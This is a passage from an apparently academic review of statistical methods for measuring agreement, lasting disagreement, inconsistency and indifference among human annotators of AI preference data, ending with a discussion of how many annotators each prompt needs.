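Tamber and colleagues describe the low omit kappa as deflated and attribute it largely to the base rate. This is only partly convincing, because the low kappa also reflects real disagreement, hidden by the raw agreement, about which responses left something out. Annotators marked omissions 16.5% of the time and disagreed on 24.2% of omit labels. Each annotator in a pair was therefore the only one to mark an omission in 12.1% of cases, and both marked one in 4.4% (16.5 − 12.1). When one annotator saw an omission, the other saw it only about 27% of the time (4.4/16.5), not far above the 16.5% expected from unrelated labels. For leaks, the figure was roughly 81%. A rare label doesn't by itself force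 kappa down to 0.12. If annotators had agreed on 88% of omit labels, as they did for leaks, kappa would have been about 0.56 at the same base rate.

A plausible reason for this disagreement is that the annotators saw the two responses but not the long record of emails, calendars and other data that the agent had read, so they mostly judged omissions by what the other response contained. Majority labels seem to be better than individual ones. On 60 responses that Tamber and colleagues labelled themselves, the majority omit label matched theirs with a kappa of 0.39, compared with 0.62 for leaks. The sample is small, though, and the raw agreement may be slightly too high because Tamber and colleagues sought extra annotators when the first ones reached no clear majority.

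### Ordered answers and missing annotators

On a scale of helpfulness from 0 to 4, a 3 and a 4 are almost the same answer, but ordinary kappa treats them as just as different as a 0 and a 4. Weighted kappa takes the distance into account:

κ_w = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij

Here O_ij is how often one annotator answers i and the other j, E_ij is how often that combination would occur by chance, and w_ij is the penalty for it. With quadratic weights, w_ij = (i − j)², so a gap of four points carries 16 times the penalty of a gap of one.

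Wang, Dong and colleagues used this measure for the scores in HelpSteer2. Kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 in the initial collection, 0.706 after clearer guidelines and the first rounds of filtering, and 0.791 after the last round. The filtering would have raised kappa by itself, so it is unknown how much of the rise came from the clearer guidelines. Kappa for coherence was only 0.428 after the last round, probably partly because almost every response was coherent. The average coherence score was 3.6 out of 4, which creates the same difficulty as a rare label.

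Krippendorff's alpha is a more flexible relative of kappa:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between labels that different annotators gave to the same item, with each item weighted by its number of labels. D_e is the average distance between any two labels in the dataset. The researcher chooses a distance to suit the data. For unordered options, it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and for numerical scores, it can be the squared difference. An alpha of 0.38 means that annotators disagree 62% as much as they would by chance.

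Alpha also works when items have different numbers of annotators. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) compared it with Fleiss's kappa in simulations and found little difference when the data were complete. But the usual form of Fleiss's kappa needs the same number of labels on every item, so researchers have to discard any item with a label missing, whereas alpha can use any item with at least two labels. When Zapf and colleagues deleted half of the labels at random, discarding the incomplete items made Fleiss's kappa about 25% too low, while alpha was off by less than 1%. Alpha therefore seems well suited to HelpSteer2, whose thousand annotators rarely judged the same samples, but Wang, Dong and colleagues give that sparseness as their reason for choosing Cohen's kappa. The simulations don't cover projects that add annotators where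 people disagree, because labels in those projects are not missing at random.

Researchers often describe these coefficients with words, such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" for anything above 0.60. Zapf and colleagues advise caution, because the values depend so strongly on how common each label is that they may not be comparable between studies. They also recommend bootstrap confidence intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling items, each with all its labels, and recalculating the coefficient. Lv and colleagues' bootstrap interval for Fleiss's kappa, 0.412 to 0.444, is narrow because they had thousands of comparisons.

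### Rankings

Rank correlations compare two annotators' whole rankings instead of their first choices. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of responses that both annotators put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total. For the rankings A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D, which differ on one pair out of six,

τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

Spearman's rho uses the difference d between the positions that the two annotators give each response:

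ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In this case n = 4, A and B each move one place, and rho = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. If the second annotator had ranked the responses D, B, C, A, the first choices would again differ, but tau would be −0.67 and rho −0.8. Both coefficients range from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

With more than two annotators, a researcher can average rho over every pair of annotators on a prompt. Moons and Vandervieren describe a version that corrects for chance by comparing this average with the average rho between rankings of all the items. Another option is Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (the annotators' rankings have no common order) to 1 (all the rankings are identical). *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a project that used W to check whether four data-visualisation specialists agreed well enough to form a consensus ranking. The team then chose the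 automated judge whose ranking was closest to that consensus, as measured by the sum of tau and rho.

A high W would support using a consensus ranking, but a low W is harder to interpret. If half of the annotators rank the responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them D, C, B, A, every response has the same average position and W is 0. A large panel ranking at random would also give a W close to 0.

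### How the definition moves the headline

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that 39% of MultiPref's comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2's were contested. They counted a comparison as contested if annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one had more than a slight preference, so two slight preferences in opposite directions did not count.

A stricter rule counts only the comparisons on which some annotators clearly preferred A and others clearly preferred B. Under this rule, the figure fell to 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2. Which dataset is more divided therefore depends on the rule, since MultiPref has more contested comparisons under the looser one.

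Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. These values fit the looser ranking, but they also reflect how strongly annotators prefer a response. On a scale from "A is clearly better" to "B is clearly better", two annotators who both prefer A lower the kappa if one preference is slight and the other clear. The 0.389 is far below the 0.791 that Wang, Dong and colleagues reported for the same dataset. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had restored the disputed items and were apparently measuring agreement on the difference between two responses' scores rather than on each score.

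Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness. An average of 3.1 people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases. Any difference counted as disagreement, even if two people chose "agree" and a third chose "strongly agree".

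A figure as high as 85.3% doesn't require much conflict. Suppose that for every response half of people would answer "agree", a quarter "neutral" and a quarter "strongly agree". Three raters would give varying answers 84% of the time, even though nobody is on the "disagree" side. Ali and colleagues' alpha for toxicity, between 0.33 and 0.44 within the demographic groups they examined, does indicate considerable disagreement. But their conclusion that the 85.3% figure demonstrates "conflicting human preferences" goes too far, because the raters never chose between two responses. If one person rates two responses 5 and 4 and another rates them 4 and 3, their ratings differ on both responses even though they prefer the same one.

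| Data | Headline | What counts as disagreement | Annotators per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 39% | Opposite preferences, at least one of them clear | 4 |
| MultiPref | 11% | Clear preferences for both responses | 4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 24% | Opposite preferences, at least one of them clear | 3 to 5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 15% | Clear preferences for both responses | 3 to 5 |
| Lv and colleagues | 42% | Any split in a choice between two reports | 3 |
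| Ali and colleagues | 85.3% | Any difference between ratings of one response | 3.1 on average |

Even the 39% and 24% are not directly comparable, although Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied the same rule to both datasets. MultiPref's annotators stated directly whether a preference was clear, whereas in HelpSteer2 a clear preference is a gap of at least two points between separate scores. MultiPref also used four annotators per comparison, and HelpSteer2 used three. If 20% of annotators dissented on every prompt and there were no ties, 59% of comparisons would be contested with four annotators and 48% with three, so some of the gap could come from MultiPref's fourth annotator.

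Researchers can remove the effect of panel size by calculating a pairwise disagreement rate from the individual labels. They would still have to decide how to handle ties, and the two datasets would still contain different prompts and people. Researchers cannot convert Ali and colleagues' 85.3% into a rate of opposite preferences this way, because that would require the same people to rate two responses to the same prompt.

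## Lasting disagreement, inconsistency and indifference

Suppose 1,000 people each judge the necklace comparison once, and 500 of them pick the short answer. Two people chosen at random would differ about half the time. A developer can't tell from this split what people want, because at least three different populations would produce it.

In a divided population, half of the people always choose the short answer and half always choose the long one. In a random population, each person prefers one answer when choosing, but that preference is random and may change next time. In an indifferent population, nobody prefers either answer, but the screen has only two buttons, so people click one or the other.

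| Population | One forced choice each | Same person asked twice | "No preference" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 50% short, 50% long | Never gives different answers | 50% short, 50% long |
| Random | 50% short, 50% long | Gives different answers half the time | 50% short, 50% long |
| Indifferent | 50% short, 50% long | Gives different answers half the time | 100% no preference |

The divided population has lasting disagreement, the random one has inconsistency, and the indifferent one has neither until people have to choose between the answers. Real populations presumably mix all three. The mixture matters to a developer because two groups with firm preferences may need different chatbots, while indifferent people would be content with either answer.

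### What one forced choice per person leaves open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly what researchers can learn from each way of asking. They describe an annotator's attitude to a given comparison with two numbers. One is a, the chance that the annotator has no strict preference. The other is m, the chance of strictly preferring response A minus the chance of strictly preferring B, which runs from −1 (always B) to 1 (always A). Three figures then describe the population:

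average preference μ = mean of m

lasting disagreement τ = variance of m across annotators

indifference α = mean of a

The model assumes that annotators with no strict preference flip a fair coin when they have to choose. The share of people who choose A is then

(1 + μ) / 2

Neither τ nor α appears in this formula. μ is 0 in all three populations above, but τ is 1 in the divided population and 0 in the other two, and α is 1 only in the indifferent one. Increasing the number of annotators per prompt from 4 to 4,000 improves the estimate of μ but doesn't help estimate τ or α. The disagreement rate doesn't help either, because it depends only on the same vote shares.

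The vote does set limits. Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination satisfying

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

is compatible with the vote, and no other combination is. For a 60/40 vote, μ is 0.2, so lasting disagreement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.96 and indifference anywhere from 0 to 0.8. At one extreme, 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B. At another, only 20% of people have any preference, all of them for A, and the other 80% flip coins. A 90/10 vote leaves much less room, with at most 0.36 for lasting disagreement and 0.2 for indifference. The uncertainty is therefore greatest for closely contested comparisons, where a developer most needs to know the cause.

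Suppose a developer wants to personalise the chatbot for a divided population but treat disagreement in a random one as noise. If the two populations vote identically, any rule based on anonymous one-off votes will make the wrong choice at least half the time for at least one of them, however many votes it uses.

### Asking the same person twice

A second answer from the same annotator to the same comparison supplies one of the missing figures. For two different annotators, the disagreement rate is 2p(1 − p), as before, where p is the share who choose A. Since p is (1 + μ) / 2, this becomes

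disagreement between annotators = (1 − μ²) / 2

For one annotator who answers twice, record a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1. The product of the two choices is 1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so

chance of differing = (1 − average product) / 2

Both answers average that person's own m, so the product averages m². Across the population, the mean of m² is μ² + τ, because a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Therefore

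disagreement of annotators with themselves = (1 − μ² − τ) / 2

Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves

disagreement between annotators − disagreement with themselves = τ / 2

The rate at which annotators disagree with one another, minus the rate at which they contradict their own earlier answers, is half the lasting disagreement. If the first rate is no higher than the second, none of the disagreement is lasting.

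Suppose 60% of people prefer A, 40% prefer B, and everyone picks the response they prefer 90% of the time. The share choosing A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so two people differ with probability 2 × 0.58 × 0.42, or 48.7%. One person asked twice gives different answers with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. The gap is 30.7%, and the lasting disagreement is twice that, or 0.614. Calculating it directly gives the same result, since m is 0.8 for 60% of people and −0.8 for the rest, with a mean of 0.16 and a variance of 0.64 − 0.0256 = 0.614. Lasting differences account for about 63% of the disagreement between annotators (30.7/48.7), and inconsistency accounts for the rest.

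The estimate for a single comparison will be rough unless many people answer it twice. But the identity also holds for averages over prompts, so researchers could have a few people answer each of several hundred comparisons twice and estimate the average lasting disagreement in the dataset. They would have to calculate both rates on the same comparisons, since people may contradict themselves more on some prompts than on others.

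Saravanan and colleagues tested their results on simulated populations, each of which called for one of three actions: averaging out noise, personalising, or asking for richer feedback. They matched the votes across the three kinds of population. A decision rule that used only one-off votes did little better than guessing. With repeated answers, the rule could recognise populations with a lot of lasting disagreement, and with a "no preference" option it could recognise indifferent ones, but it needed both to choose reliably among the three actions. The tests used 512 one-off votes per comparison and synthetic data built from the constructions in the proofs, so they confirm the mathematics but are not evidence of how real annotators behave.

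### Allowing "no preference"

Repeated forced choices can't distinguish inconsistency from indifference. In the worked example, 58% choose A, two people differ 48.7% of the time, and one person differs from themselves 18% of the time. The same figures would come from a population in which nobody makes slips, 40% always choose A, 24% always choose B, and 36% have no preference and flip a coin each time.

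| | 60/40 split, 90% reliable | 40% A, 24% B, 36% indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A when forced | 58% | 58% |
| Two people differ | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| One person differs from themselves | 18% | 18% |
| Choose "no preference" if allowed | 0% | 36% |

In the model, the share of people who choose "no preference" is α, and the share who choose A minus the share who choose B is μ. Offering a "no preference" option doesn't separate the divided population from the random one, because everybody in the random population also has some preference at the moment of choosing. Researchers need repeated answers as well to estimate all three figures.

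Asking several annotators to judge the same comparison twice also shows who is indifferent. A 36% rate of "no preference" could mean that 36% of people never care about this comparison, or that everyone is undecided 36% of the time. If the same people give that answer both times, the first explanation is right.

Assuming that indifferent annotators choose as if flipping a fair coin makes forced choice look better than it is, because they may have habits. Suppose half of the annotators are indifferent and, when they have to choose, pick the longer response 80% of the time because it looks more thorough. The other half have firm preferences that split evenly. The longer response then gets 65% of the votes, so forced choice gets even the average preference wrong. Shuffling the order on screen would correct for a habit of clicking the left-hand button, but not for a habit of choosing the longer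 text.

Annotators may also press a single "no preference" button for different reasons. One may think the two responses are equally good, while another may be unable to compare a warmer response with a more accurate one. Saravanan and colleagues show that researchers can measure these two groups separately only if the screen offers separate answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend options such as "unsure" or "cannot judge", and advise against penalising annotators who use them. They add that heavy use of these options may point to ambiguous items or unclear criteria.

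All this relies on annotators using the "no preference" button as intended. An annotator who clicks carelessly would presumably press each of the three buttons about equally often, and so look indifferent about a third of the time. One who wants to finish quickly may press "no preference" to avoid reading two long responses. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers. That is good evidence that forced answers conceal missing opinions, but some of the change may come from people choosing the option that takes the least effort.

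### Following annotators across prompts

Most annotators judge many different comparisons, even if they never judge the same one twice. When a dataset includes annotator identifiers, each annotator's judgments across comparisons can partly make up for the lack of repeats.

Suppose one camp in the worked example prefers concise responses on every prompt and the other prefers long ones, and people choose according to their camp's preference 90% of the time. Two people from the same camp then make the same choice on 82% of prompts, and two people from opposite camps on 18%. In a random population, every pair matches about half the time. Over 50 shared prompts, these rates give roughly 41, 9 and 25 matches, which are easy to tell apart. Real camps will be less clear-cut, and researchers have to allow for prompts on which almost everyone agrees, since matches on those prompts are weak evidence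 that two people belong to the same camp.

If an annotator firmly prefers the short answer about necklaces for a reason that applies to no other prompt, that choice will look like noise beside their other choices. Patterns across prompts can therefore show that some disagreement is lasting, but a lack of patterns doesn't show that the rest is inconsistency. Finding out whether it is requires asking the same annotators the same question again.

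Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, for a broad class of methods, no amount of anonymous data would reveal how much people differ, even though a reward model learns from many prompts at once. They suppose that people belong to types, each with its own reward function. For any two responses, the variance of the reward gap across types measures how much their preferences differ.

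Anonymous votes can look the same in two populations that disagree by different amounts. In the first population, everyone has a reward gap of 0.405 in favour of the concise response and so chooses it 60% of the time. In the second, half of the people choose it 90% of the time and half choose it 30% of the time, which also averages 60%. The variance of the reward gap is 0 in the first population and about 2.3 in the second.

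The result covers M-estimators, which fit a model by minimising a sum of separate penalties, one for each label, as ordinary reward-model training does. Because the penalties are separate and the labels are anonymous, the differences between types average out, leaving only the overall probability of each choice. No M-estimator can therefore be consistent for the variance, meaning that its estimate can't be relied on to approach the true value as the data grow. The proof also assumes that the two responses in each comparison come independently from the same distribution, as when a chatbot answers the same prompt twice. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might identify types in anonymous data if they make additional assumptions.

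Very little annotator information is enough to get round the obstacle. Shirali and colleagues need only pairs of labels known to come from the same person, and the two labels can concern different prompts. They train a model to predict the chance that one person makes both of two given choices, and then apply it to the same comparison twice. Let J₁ be the predicted chance that a person would choose the concise response both times, and J₂ the chance that they would choose it once and then the long one. The variance across types in the chance of choosing the concise response is

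J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²

For the population of 90% and 30% choosers, J₁ is 0.45 and J₂ is 0.15, so the variance is 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09. On Saravanan and colleagues' scale, which codes the two choices as 1 and −1, this is a lasting disagreement of 0.36.

Dividing this by the squared slope of the logistic function at the average gap gives an approximate variance of reward gaps. In this example, the approximation gives 1.8 instead of 2.3, because the two types are far apart and the logistic function curves between them. The method also replaces repeated answers with a model's guesses, which are only as good as the patterns that link different prompts.

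### Memory and fatigue

The identity for repeated answers assumes that an annotator's second answer is independent of the first, given the annotator's attitude. This assumption fails if annotators remember what they chose or are more tired the second time.

Memory makes disagreement look more lasting than it is. In the worked example, if people remembered half of their first answers and repeated them, they would contradict themselves 9% of the time instead of 18%, and the estimate of lasting disagreement would rise from 0.61 to 0.79. If people chose at random the first time and remembered every answer, they would look exactly like two groups with firm, opposing preferences.

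Fatigue instead lowers the estimate of lasting disagreement. If people pick their preferred response 90% of the time at first but only 70% of the time when they see the comparison again, they contradict themselves on 34% of comparisons. Comparing this with the first round's disagreement between annotators gives an estimate of 0.29, less than half the true figure. Real changes of mind between sessions would also lower the estimate, which is a reason not to leave too long between them.

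Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. For major datasets, they recommend having the same people repeat 20 to 30% of items after one or two weeks. An annotator may still remember a striking pair of responses after reading 20 others, so the longer delay seems safer for measuring lasting disagreement, although some annotators won't come back.

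They also suggest repeating at least 15 to 20 items per person to estimate each annotator's consistency reliably. For forced choices, this is optimistic. An annotator who contradicts themselves 18% of the time would do so on three or four of 20 items on average, but anything from one to seven would be unsurprising. Someone clicking at random would contradict themselves on about ten. Twenty repeats are therefore enough to identify most random clickers, but not to rank careful annotators by consistency.

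### How stable real ratings are

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgments in existing data. PRISM, the dataset of personal conversations, contains some by accident, because participants sometimes sent the same message again and got the same reply. They found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same reply, from the same model to the same message, differed by at least 15 points on PRISM's 100-point scale. The average gap in these cases was 35 points. One person said "Hello" three times, received the same friendly greeting each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

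The researchers then judged the cause of each case. They classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, their term for ratings by people who have no real opinion but must give an answer. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One annotator rated a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. Four cases looked like confusion or inattention, and one like real ambivalence. Non-attitudes are close to indifference, and constructed preferences are one source of inconsistency.

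The researchers acknowledge that these labels are their interpretations, and some cases have other explanations. PRISM participants rated up to four models' answers to an opening message together, so the same greeting might score 10 beside three warmer ones and 100 beside three worse ones. A change in a person's rating of one response also may not change whether they prefer it to another, if their rating of the other would have changed too.

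The 44 cases can't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for their large gaps. More broadly, 19.9% of 683 pairs of similar items in PRISM had ratings at least 15 points apart, but this figure probably overstates inconsistency. Of the 136 pairs with such gaps, 135 had identical messages but only 65 also had identical replies. In the others, the participant may have preferred one reply.

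In PluriHarms, the second dataset, 100 annotators rated prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be to answer them. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's ratings of prompts with similar meanings. On three pairs that they considered equivalent, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another such request.

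Rating two prompts differently is inconsistent only if the prompts are equivalent, and a single researcher decided which ones were. Annotators as a group rated one of the reactor prompts 15 points more harmful than the other. One prompt mentions "ignoring alarms" and the other mentions maximising power output, so many people seem to have read them as different requests. Only 5% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart to a pair of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, which left less to interpret.

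### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the more inconsistent PluriHarms annotators reversed the majority label, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points. For this filtering, they measured inconsistency differently, without using repeated or equivalent prompts.

For this measure, three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator and theme with at least five prompts, the researchers calculated

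inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that annotator's ratings

A ratio well below 1 means the annotator rates prompts on the same theme much more similarly than prompts in general. Most annotators had an average ratio below 1.

But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose a theme has five prompts of increasing severity. An annotator who rates all five at 100 has a ratio of 0, which counts as perfect consistency. One who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 has a much higher ratio, even if they would give the same ratings next week. A high ratio may therefore reflect careful distinctions rather than unstable judgment.

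This could also help explain the correlation of −0.65 between an annotator's inconsistency ratio and their average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. Alternatively, strict annotators may score as consistent partly because they rate nearly everything on a dangerous theme close to 100, which leaves their ratings little room to vary.

The 13.2 points are the difference between the average ratings of annotators below and above the median ratio. The paper's abstract wrongly describes this difference as the effect of filtering. If the two halves are equal in size, removing the more inconsistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

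The 18.6% is also hard to interpret. In one analysis, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and compared their majority labels with the full pool's. Labels changed on 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. It also gives no figure for panels drawn from a random half, which would show how many labels change just because the pool is smaller.

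The analysis establishes that the choice of annotators affects the labels, but not that the filtered labels are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. If lenient annotators hold a stable view that most of these prompts are harmless, the filter removes a real minority and makes the remaining annotators look more united than the population. The researchers found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so the filter probably wouldn't disproportionately exclude any of the demographic groups they examined, though it could still exclude people who share an opinion but not an age, sex or income bracket.

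A safer test would be to give the lenient annotators the same questions again. If their ratings stayed the same, removing these annotators would discard an opinion. If their ratings varied, the case for giving them less weight would be much stronger.

### Consistent answers to different questions

Even perfect consistency doesn't show that annotators are judging the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could repeat their own answers in every session while judging a different quality from the others.

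In the necklace comparison, someone who equates helpfulness with information will reliably choose the 356-word list, while someone who equates it with a quick answer will reliably choose the 53-word reply. Their disagreement would reappear if they were asked again, so it would correctly be classed as lasting. But the two people might want the same answer if they were buying the necklace themselves. Saravanan and colleagues caution that their measure includes any stable difference between annotators, whether it comes from their values or their reading of the task.

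Developers could offer personalised chatbots to people who want different things, but if people only read an instruction differently, the instruction needs to be clearer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they reached their judgments, and replacing broad criteria with narrower ones such as "accurate" or "complete". A project could also ask the same people narrower questions about the same responses. If they agreed about which response was more informative and which was quicker to use, but still preferred different ones, a misunderstanding of "helpful" would no longer plausibly explain their disagreement.

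## How many annotators each prompt needs

A project that can pay for 4,000 labels could collect one on each of 4,000 prompts, ten on each of 400, or 100 on each of 40. Using more prompts helps most when estimating an average over the whole dataset, but learning how people divide on a particular prompt requires more annotators for that prompt.

### The error in an average

Suppose researchers want to know how often people prefer the concise response, averaged over all the prompts they might have used. They record each label as 1 for the concise response and 0 for the long one. If a share q of people prefer the concise response on a given prompt, then the label from annotator j on prompt i is

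y_ij = q_i + e_ij

where e_ij is the annotator's departure from that prompt's average. The between-prompt variance, σ_b², is the variance of q across prompts. The within-prompt variance, σ_w², is the average of q(1 − q), which is half the average disagreement rate.

The mean of K independent labels on one prompt has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/K, because all K labels share the same q but have separate departures from it. Averaging over N prompts divides this by N:

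variance = σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(NK)

For a fixed budget of T = NK labels, the variance of the estimated overall average is (Kσ_b² + σ_w²)/T. This variance grows with K unless every prompt has the same split, so one annotator per prompt is best for estimating an overall average.

For example, suppose 80% of people prefer the concise response on half of the prompts and 40% prefer it on the other half. The between-prompt variance is then 0.04 and the within-prompt variance is 0.20. With 4,000 labels and K = 1, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is 0.0077. With K = 10 it rises to 0.0122, and the project would need 10,000 labels to get back to 0.0077.

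But with one annotator per prompt, the labels give only the sum of the two variances, 0.24, so disagreement cannot be estimated. The next table shows how useful the same 4,000 labels are for three aims.

| Annotators per prompt | Prompts | Standard error of overall share | Standard error of average disagreement rate | Standard error of one prompt's 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.0077 | no estimate | 0.49 |
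| 2 | 2,000 | 0.0084 | 0.0110 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.0095 | 0.0082 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.0122 | 0.0077 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 100 | 0.0212 | 0.0100 | 0.08 |

Using two annotators per prompt instead of one makes it possible to estimate disagreement and only slightly reduces the precision of the overall share. Four or more annotators improve the estimate of average disagreement further, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of labels. In this example, about eight annotators per prompt is best, but anything from four to 20 is nearly as good. With more than 20, the project has too few prompts to represent the rest of the prompts.

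### Estimating one prompt's split

For a single prompt, only the number of annotators matters. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of the estimated share as p(1 − p)/m, where m annotators judge the prompt and p is the true share. A 95% margin of error of ten points, enough to separate an estimate of 60/40 from an even split, requires

m = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1² ≈ 96

Even with 96 annotators, researchers would miss a real 60/40 split about half the time, because the estimate would fall below 60% and they could not rule out an even split. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the number of annotators needed for a 90% chance of detecting a split as about 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance from 50%. Lee derived this formula for deciding which of two chatbots people prefer, but the calculation is the same for two responses. A 60/40 split requires 263 annotators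 and a 56/44 split requires 731, so a smaller panel's failure to find a clear winner is weak evidence that people are evenly divided.

By this standard, most shared-prompt datasets provide little information about individual prompts. Ten annotators, the minimum for Community Alignment's shared prompts, give a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. Zhang, Milli and colleagues' survey had roughly 1,000 people per country, which gives a margin of about three points. Even with that many people, researchers would need to ask the same people again to distinguish lasting disagreement from inconsistency.

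### Why studies recommend different numbers

Published advice ranges from one annotator per item to more than 100, mainly because researchers have tested different aims.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) wanted to rank machine translation systems. Professional translators marked errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three translators rating every system's version of a document. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings and measured how often a second study would agree with the direction of every significant difference found in the first.

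Rating n documents once each gave consistently more stable system rankings than rating n/2 documents twice each, as the variance formula predicts for an average. Disagreement about individual documents also largely cancelled out. When two English–Chinese translators ranked the systems, Kendall's tau between their rankings averaged only 0.29 on single documents but was 0.85 over all the documents they shared. Riley and colleagues caution that their advice may not apply to non-expert annotators.

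Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reached a very different answer in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They fitted simulations to datasets such as ratings of toxic comments, then compared two artificial models. Model A's responses came from the same distribution as the human ratings, and model B's from a slightly altered one. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 annotators per item to detect A's advantage in mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's mean rating and the human mean on each item.

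Gaps between the predicted and observed shares on individual prompts do not cancel out the way errors in an overall average do. Suppose 60% of people prefer the concise response on every prompt, and one model correctly predicts 60% while another predicts 100%. With one annotator per prompt, the correct model's gap is 0.4 when the annotator prefers the concise response and 0.6 otherwise, an average of 0.48. The wrong model's gaps are 0 and 1, an average of 0.40, so it looks better no matter how many prompts the project adds. With 100 annotators per prompt, the correct model's average gap falls to about 0.04, while the wrong model's stays at 0.40.

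The best split between annotators and items therefore depends on the metric. Homan and colleagues found that extra annotators helped more than extra items for mean absolute error. When they instead counted the items on which model A was closer to the human mean, extra items helped more, because small errors in that mean rarely change which model is closer.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the simulations to unordered labels. For each metric, they found the smallest budget that could separate the two models and the K that worked best within it. Accuracy compares the most common labels, while total variation compares the whole distribution of labels on each item.

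| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels, K = 1 | 1,000 labels, K = 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 labels, K = 1 | 500 labels, K = 80 |
| D3code (offensiveness) | 2,500 labels, K = 2 | 1,000 labels, K = 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 labels, K = 1 | 250 labels, K = 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 labels, K = 100 | 250 labels, K = 240 |

These results support a larger K for studying the spread of opinion, but the largest values are impractical. With K = 240, a budget of 250 labels covers only one tweet. One tweet can be enough in the simulation because model B is worse by the same proportion on every item, whereas a real model may do well on some prompts and badly on others. Each simulated model also gives K responses per item, so part of the benefit of a larger K comes from extra model responses, which are much cheaper than human labels.

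Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that about 1,000 annotations can be enough if researchers choose the right K for their metric. That figure comes from a comparison in which 30% of model B's distribution was noise. Models closer in quality would need more labels.

The value of another label also fell quickly in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which used some of a panel's votes to predict its opinion in three datasets. In one dataset, the first additional vote on an item reduced the prediction loss by 0.583 and the next by only 0.221. Spreading a fixed budget across items beat concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 comparisons, significantly in 14. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) trained models on labels from 3 to 100 annotators per item, and again the number needed depended on the metric.

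### When one person labels many prompts

The variance formula so far assumes that labels on different prompts are independent, but an annotator who likes brevity will favour the concise response across prompts.

Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, gives a formula that allows for this. If σ_P² is the variance between prompts, σ_A² the variance between annotators' general leanings and σ_E² everything else, then with M annotators who label equally often,

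variance = σ_P²/N + σ_A²/M + σ_E²/(NK)

In the example with 4,000 labels, suppose that 0.02 of the within-prompt variance of 0.20 comes from general leanings.

| Annotators | Labels each | Standard error, 4,000 prompts, K = 1 | Standard error, 400 prompts, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 0.0236 | 0.0254 |
| 400 | 10 | 0.0102 | 0.0140 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.0077 | 0.0122 |

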